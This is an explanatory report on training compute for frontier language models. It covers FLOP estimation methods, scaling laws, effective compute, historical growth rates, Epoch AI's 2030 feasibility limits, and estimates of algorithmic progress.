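# Training compute for frontier AI models: how fast it grows, when the next thousandfold increase is feasible, and what that means for reasoning training

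## What training compute and effective compute measure

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to train an AI model. Forecasters track it closely for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks AI models and chips, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. Developers also found better methods over those years, so the same amount of compute now produces a better model. Effective compute includes both kinds of progress by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods.

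Chips, electricity and money limit how long the growth can continue. It is less clear what further growth would achieve, particularly for reasoning training, a newer stage in which models practise on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

### Units and stages of training

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Large counts are written in scientific notation, so 3.8e25 means 3.8 × 10^25. A language model is essentially a very long chain of these operations. Its parameters are the billions of numbers in the chain that training adjusts. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token averages just under four characters of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd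 of Models* (2024).

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. This produces the base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. It includes reasoning training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes out long solutions and an automatic check rewards those with a correct result. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it takes further compute for every token the model reads or writes.

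Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system, which excludes experiments and failed runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek does the same in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where the reported cost of $5.576 million leaves out all earlier research and trial runs. That cost covers 2.788 million chip-hours, of which pretraining took 2.664 million and post-training only 5,000. Including post-training barely changes the total for a model like this, but it matters once a developer puts substantial compute into reasoning training.

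### Two ways to count

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual formula from the structure of the model. A token on its way through the model meets each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and that costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

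training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15e23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14e23. The formula leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another (attention), which grows with the length of the text. For the 8,192-token texts in Llama 3's main pretraining stage, the omitted computation is about 4%, according to the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues' paper. For texts of several hundred thousand tokens, it would be more than half of the total computation in a model with standard attention.

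Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so only those active parameters belong in the formula. Epoch AI's *Estimation* and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, both prescribe this. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7e24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2e26 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 33.

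Llama 3 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.79e25 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8e25.

The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Memory and network delays account for the rest, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3 405B. NVIDIA states a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta measured 400 trillion and reported a utilisation of 41%. The cluster therefore ran at about 6.6e18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 3.8e25 FLOP would take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days without a stop, which is a plausible length for a large run.

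That calculation produces the training time as its result, so it is only a sanity check. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, which allows a proper comparison. The model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give an estimate of 3.3e24 FLOP. The hardware estimate is 3.8e24 FLOP, based on 2.664 million hours on H800s (the H100's export version for China, which should have the same peak speed) at an assumed 40% utilisation. The two estimates differ by about 15%.

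GPT-4's training compute can be estimated only from its hardware, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training data. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of compute growth, assumes about 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, at 3e14 FLOP/s each, for a combined peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s. The essay estimates a total of about 2e25 FLOP, which would take about 80 days at 40% utilisation. The chip count comes from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and other rumours range from 20,000 to 25,000. Epoch AI grades its own GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", which means a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. The error is probably much smaller than that, since the rumoured chip counts are close together and utilisation rarely varies much, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule out an error of a factor of two.

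### Why number formats muddy the count

Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they run faster with fewer bits. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8, twice its speed in the 16-bit format BF16. The coarser rounding could in principle harm training, but when DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, the prediction error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

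The number format doesn't affect the count from the model, because each token uses the same parameters in either format. It does affect the hardware count. If we assume that DeepSeek-V3's chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak, the chip-hours give 7.6e24 FLOP, more than double the count from the model. The run actually achieved about 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is the same speed as 17% of the 8-bit peak.

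Epoch AI's database does not correct for number format, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and gets the full speedup can double its recorded FLOP without buying more chips. *Slowdown After 2028* therefore gives two figures for models that developers pretrained on about 100,000 H100s in 2024: possibly 3e26 FLOP in BF16, or about twice that in FP8. Formats are still shrinking, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports using 4-bit numbers for some of the model's parameters and measures inference compute in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". A common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

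### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with model size and data well chosen, loss falls as a power of compute:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

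Increasing compute tenfold thus multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts it by 21% and a thousandfold increase by 29%. Forecasters talk in factors of ten because each one brings the same proportional improvement. The step from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP cuts the loss by the same percentage as the step from 1e24 to 1e25, but takes ten times as much additional compute.

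Kaplan and colleagues noted that the power-law curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later versions of the law add a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the power law describes only the loss above that floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one regime to another.

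*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended putting most new compute into model size. A thousandfold increase in compute then means a model about 32 times larger, trained on about 32 times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper at inference.

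A model with lower loss predicts text better, including, in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, kinds of text it had not trained on. But loss doesn't show which new tasks a model can do. When planning Llama 3 405B, Meta therefore forecast benchmark scores in two steps. Its researchers first related compute to the probability that small models gave to a benchmark's correct answers, using runs of up to 1e22 FLOP. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, with the older Llama 2 models as extra data points. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the finished model's score, which is a good result for an extrapolation over more than three orders of magnitude. But because the curve is S-shaped, the same fall in loss can change a score a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all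 at either end. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from doing a week of someone's work.

### Effective compute

Suppose that last year's method needs 3e25 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches it with 1e25. The new method needs a third of the compute, so it counts as a threefold compute-equivalent gain. A developer who now spends the full 3e25 FLOP on the new method gets a model that would have taken 9e25 by the old one, and 9e25 is its effective compute. In general:

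effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses Epoch AI researchers' definition of effective compute: the increase in scale that would match a model's performance without a given innovation. The essay puts overall progress at about 15x effective compute a year. Fivefold growth in raw compute and a threefold gain from better methods would together produce that rate, though estimates of the gain from methods vary widely.

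The Chinchilla model, from the 2022 work on model size and tokens, is a clear example of a gain from method. It used the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. More recently, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, three quarters of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Yet in DeepSeek's internal evaluations, its base model surpasses that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. The gain is therefore more than a factor of 1.3, but benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine how much more.

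"Algorithmic" is a loose term here because it also covers better data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model that performs about as well as V4-Pro's with 8 to 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and attributes this partly to better selection of training data. Having fewer active parameters reduces the compute per token, but the saving over a whole training run also depends on the number of tokens.

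Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in effective compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, tripling effective compute lowers the loss by only about 5%, and a 1% error in measuring the loss changes the estimated compute multiplier by about 22%. The 0.25% by which FP8 might raise DeepSeek's loss is equivalent to losing about 5% of compute, which is very little compared with a doubling of speed.

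### From growth rates to waiting times

If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, a thousandfold increase takes

years = ln(1000) / ln(g)

The table applies this to four growth rates that recur in the debate, and to the 5x rate combined with a 3x yearly gain from better methods. The 5x and 2.5x rates come from Epoch AI, and the 3.55x and 1.4x rates come from *Slowdown After 2028*.

| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Years to 10x | Years to 100x | Years to 1,000x |
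|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15x | Effective compute, if methods add 3x to 5x | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5x | Training compute of the largest language models since 2020 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 3.55x | Speed of the largest training systems, 2022 to 2026 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 1.4x | Computing power per dollar | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 |

Small revisions to the slowest growth rates can change the wait by years. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for chip performance per dollar is 1.49x a year since 2023, which alone would shorten the wait in the last row from 20.5 years to 17.3. The rows also track different quantities. If training runs grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of the world's new chips that a run uses doubles each year unless runs get longer or number formats get coarser, and that doubling cannot continue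 indefinitely.

A "thousandfold" increase is therefore ambiguous without a starting point and a kind of compute. A thousand times GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP is 2e28 FLOP, while a thousand times the 3e26 FLOP of the largest 2024 runs is 3e29. The second target is 15 times the first, a gap that takes 1.7 years to cross if compute grows fivefold a year and 8 years if it grows 1.4-fold. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 2.6 years, while raw compute grows only about 60-fold.

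## From the first trend measurements to the 2030 projections, 2018 to 2024

### Measuring the trend

The first well-known measurement of growth in training compute came out in May 2018. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which later papers cite as *AI and Compute*, found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That is about 18 doublings in just over five years, or one every 3.4 months, equivalent to growth of 11.5x a year.

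OpenAI estimated training compute from the model's operations, from the hardware used, or from both where possible. For AlexNet, the first method gives 4.7e17 FLOP and the second gives 5e17, based on two graphics cards running for five to six days at an assumed 33% utilisation. OpenAI aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. Compute grew so much over the period studied that a threefold error at one end would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

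The choice of systems mattered more. OpenAI's sample consisted of 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and it ended with AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally expensive project. Growth in the largest training runs then almost stopped for a while. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). If growth had continued at 11.5x a year, GPT-3 would have used over 500 times as much. Within two months of OpenAI's publication, Carey had warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that the trend would soon become unaffordable.

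Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. A system qualified if, for example, it had more than 1,000 citations or had advanced the state of the art. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time. Before 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, close to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months, or 4.3x a year.

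When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, similar to OpenAI's. Their preferred explanation is that a few large companies began spending far more on training than anyone else in late 2015. A single trend line through all the systems then rises too steeply, because the expensive ones come at the end. When these large-scale models are grouped separately, their compute doubled only every 9.9 months.

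That last figure was uncertain, as the researchers more or less admit in the paper. They picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. That left only 16 models, and the 95% interval for the doubling time was 7.7 to 17.1 months.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and a simpler rule, which counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The table gives all the results as growth per year.

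| Source | Systems | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent results | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x |
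| Epoch AI | Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x |

Epoch AI summarized this growth as 4x to 5x a year. Including two old Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the frontier growth rate since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulated games that produced training data. That is reasonable for a study of pretraining, but reasoning training also uses compute to have the model produce its own practice material, so the question of whether to count such compute arises there too.

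Training compute for language models as a whole grew 9.5x a year from 2017, faster than at the frontier, because these models started small and had to catch up. Growth among the ten largest slowed to 5x a year around the release of GPT-3. In 2024, the 90% interval on that rate was 3.1x to 7.3x. The rate has held up well since, and Epoch AI's later summary narrows the interval to 4x to 6x.

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates would have predicted GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives about 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, and 5x gives 3e25. GPT-4's estimated training compute is 2e25 FLOP. However, GPT-4 was among the models used to fit those rates, which weakens the test. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have given rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, and forecasts for GPT-4 ranging from about 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP. A forecast made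 in 2020 would therefore have got only the order of magnitude roughly right.

### The last thousandfold increase

Most people know this growth through OpenAI's GPT models. The compute figures below are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Multiple of previous model | Years since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2e21 FLOP | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3e23 FLOP | 150x | 1.3 |
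| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 FLOP | about 70x | 2.8 |

Training compute rose 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in about four years, growing around 50x a year up to GPT-3 and 4.5x a year after it. GPT-2 used about a hundredth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which was already more than a year old, so OpenAI could make the jump to GPT-3 largely by matching the compute others had already used. That gap was gone after GPT-3. Forecasts that start from GPT-2 therefore count some catching up as growth at the frontier.

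GPT-3 is a better starting point. A thousand times its compute is 3e26 FLOP. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Its estimated training compute is 4.6e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest models. That is about 1,500 times GPT-3's compute after 4.7 years, an average increase of 4.7x a year. At this rate, a thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years. At the rate OpenAI measured in 2018, it would have taken 2.8 years. Measured from AlphaGo Zero, it took more than seven years.

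### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 for the ten largest models at each point in time. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Component | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found by measuring compute directly. The figures differ because each series lacks data for different models. Better utilisation may have added about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models have usable figures. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

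Of the three factors, growth in run length must stop first. GPT-4's training run reportedly took 90 to 100 days, and if run length grew 1.53x a year, runs would exceed a year about three years later. Once runs stop getting longer, the other two factors increase training compute by only 2.4x a year.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. This cost includes staff, energy and hardware, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Electricity made up 2–6% of the cost of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, while chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars.

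Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows cost rising faster, at 3.5x a year. If compute grows 5x a year while cost grows 3.5x, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, in line with the measured improvement in chips. The rest of the growth comes from larger budgets. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the cost of a run by more than 200.

### Could the trend continue to 2030?

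In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the most detailed attempt of the period to find where growth would hit a physical limit. The largest training runs then used about 5e25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at 4x a year would bring that to 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The researchers examined power, chips, data and latency separately. For each, they estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could secure for a single run, and the number of FLOP this would allow. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months. Many of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each one a probability distribution, based partly on data and partly on judgement, and simulated the outcome many times. The ranges below are 80% intervals.

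| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest feasible run |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power, network of US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

**Power.** The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 MW, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and networking. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW. All US data centres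 drew about 20 GW on average at the time.

A single 5 GW campus could reach 2e29 FLOP, but only in a run of more than 300 days. In 100 days it would reach about 7e28 FLOP. A developer could instead spread the run over several sites, as Google had already done with Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from about 40 to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW left for AI. The best-supplied company might put 26% of that 30 GW, or about 8 GW, into one run. Fibre links between sites looked like a minor problem because laying more cable costs little compared with the chips.

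A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs 16 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The main constraints on chip supply were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Silicon was not scarce, since Nvidia's expected H100 output for 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents for the largest run, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

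**Data.** The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, over 30 times the largest known training sets of 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 25e12 × 500e12 = 7.5e28 FLOP, which is less than 2e29. Epoch AI also counted images and video, whose value for training a model to reason is much less certain, and its resulting range spans more than three orders of magnitude. It left out synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that relying on such text would double the compute required.

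The 20-token rule makes this estimate optimistic. Mixture-of-experts models use up the available text at a lower level of compute, which Epoch AI mentioned but did not account for. DeepSeek-V4, described in the previous section, was trained on almost 700 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, one pass over the entire indexed web would take only about 2e27 FLOP. DeepSeek had other reasons to keep its model small, and developers can reuse text several times, but data could still become scarce much earlier than the table suggests.

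**Latency** sets a minimum duration for a training run, however many chips it uses. A model computes its layers one after another, and it has to finish one batch of text before starting the next, because each batch changes the parameters. Extra chips can process a larger batch at once, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more from each step. Assuming a batch of 60 million tokens and counting only delays inside a single server, Epoch AI calculated that the largest model trainable in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and require 6e31 FLOP. Communication between servers lowers the limit, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's final range is 15 times 2e29 FLOP.

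Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips as the second. In one place it calls such runs "very likely" possible, which is too strong, because 2e29 is only the logarithmic midpoint of its range for a network of sites, and the lower end is ten times smaller.

The projection also leaves open whether anyone would pay for such a run. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware would cost around $200 billion, assuming 30 million H100-equivalents running for three months, or half as much if the run lasted twice as long. It argued that investors might agree because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so even a modest chance of automating much of their work could justify enormous spending. A result such as more than $20 billion in revenue from a new model in its first year could, it suggested, persuade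 them. But Epoch AI did not forecast investment, so 2e29 FLOP is its estimate of what is feasible by 2030 and not a prediction.

Data centre construction has so far kept up with the projection. Growth of 4x a year implies a training run of about 8e26 FLOP at the end of 2026. The largest known data centre now has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could complete a run of that size in about 15 days at 40% utilisation.

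### Aschenbrenner's count and the case for an early slowdown

Two months before Epoch AI's projection, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. Its chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* forecasts progress by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute. According to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement (2024) of a talk by Aschenbrenner, he puts growth at about half an order of magnitude a year from training compute and another half from better algorithms. Together, these increase effective compute about tenfold each year, or by nearly five orders of magnitude from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

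Aschenbrenner also put the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at five orders of magnitude, according to The New Atlantis in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore expected a second step of the same size. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. Examples listed in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* include step-by-step reasoning and software that helps a model carry out tasks. Aschenbrenner concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human intellectual work, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

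Aschenbrenner's estimate of raw compute growth was the cautious part of his forecast. He assumed half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2x, which is less than Epoch AI assumed and less than the actual rate of about 5x from GPT-4 to Grok-3. The weakest part is the step from compute to ability. Scaling laws predict only loss, and they don't guarantee that five more orders of magnitude will again turn a "preschooler" into a "smart high-schooler", in his comparison. He seems to have been right to give unhobbling a large role. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

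One forecaster also made the case in 2024 that a lack of electricity would slow growth sharply right after GPT-5. GPT-4 had needed perhaps 25 MW. With ten times as many chips, GPT-5 would need 250 MW, more than the largest data centre of the day could supply, and another tenfold increase would require 2.5 GW. If a site of that size took four years to build, the number of chips in the largest run could grow only about 1.8x a year. The forecaster gave this slowdown just a 33% chance, partly because developers could avoid the limit by training across several sites.

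The power shortage did not occur on that schedule. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The prediction that the sequence of ever larger GPT models would break was correct, but the break came one model earlier than predicted. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each full GPT generation, and Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as the exception.

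Chips were a more immediate obstacle than electricity. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that pretraining with 100 times GPT-4's compute would require about 800,000 H100s for months. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total and needed many of them to run experiments and serve its users.

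## How much better algorithms add to raw compute

Researchers can count chips and tokens, but they have to infer the algorithmic multiplier from finished models. They estimate how much of the improvement from older to newer models comes from growth in training compute, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes any errors in the compute figures, the test scores and the assumed scaling law. Central estimates range from about 2x to 60x a year, partly because of these errors and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities.

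### The estimate of 3x a year

The standard estimate of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper collects results for more than 400 language models on three test datasets, two from Wikipedia and an older one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, it has the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude of compute.

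The analysis starts from the scaling law in the Chinchilla work:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor on the loss. The second term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. Ho and colleagues then added the calendar. They assumed that methods improve steadily, so that a parameter or a token does the work of more and more reference-year parameters or tokens:

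effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Replacing N and D with effective parameters and effective data lets the formula predict a model's loss from its size, amount of training data and date. Fitting the formula to the 231 models gives the rates a and b. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months even with no growth in raw compute.

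The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). But the researchers had tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the choice of version matters a lot. When they pooled the ten versions that best predicted models left out of the fit, the median barely moved, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold, or 3.0x a year. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a reduction that large. Raw compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

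Newer models in their data usually have both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill raised this objection. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that growth could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated. If that applies to the exponential rate, 3x a year becomes 1.13x.

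### The frontier and the followers

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and text prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress on useful tasks instead. Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, so the paper combines 38 of them, with results for 179 models, into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Results from models that took both an old and a new test make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method.

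They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises as compute grows, and b stands for the quality of methods and data. Measuring k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Fivefold annual growth in raw compute adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 a year to capability, so by this estimate better methods and data contribute about as much as raw compute.

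That conclusion rests on only twelve Llama models. The first two families give progress of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x because its slope is only 0.12. If extra compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. Across the three families, the range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be 4x or 5x.

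The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published an even higher figure in the same month. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given average score on ten benchmarks. It fits a line at each of a dozen score levels for models from 2023 to 2025. The median line shows compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

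Individual score levels give rates from 2x to 30,000x a year, mostly because each trend line is based on only a few models. At one level, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach the score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point, and as MIRI acknowledges, nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. The median is more robust than the weighted average, since excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B leaves the median at 16x but lowers the average to 44x.

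A comparison of two Alibaba models also supports a high rate of algorithmic progress. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. About 7.5 months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8e23 FLOP, which is 11 times less and corresponds to an efficiency gain of 47x a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the benchmarks, so part of the compute saved in training was spent on running the model. The two base models were very close in ability.

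Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, criticised the method as unreliable but agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. He also pointed out that developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind. His forecast for the following year was still close to MIRI's. He expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall about 13-fold, and MIRI expected it to fall 20-fold.

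MIRI's figure measures how quickly followers catch up, not how quickly the frontier moves. Suppose the best model of one year takes 1e26 FLOP to train, and a year later someone matches it with 6e24, a reduction of about 16x. The same 16x would apply to a new 1e26 FLOP run only if the new methods worked equally well at that scale. The follower may also have used methods that don't help at the frontier, especially distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 33-fold reduction was possible only because BERT already existed, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

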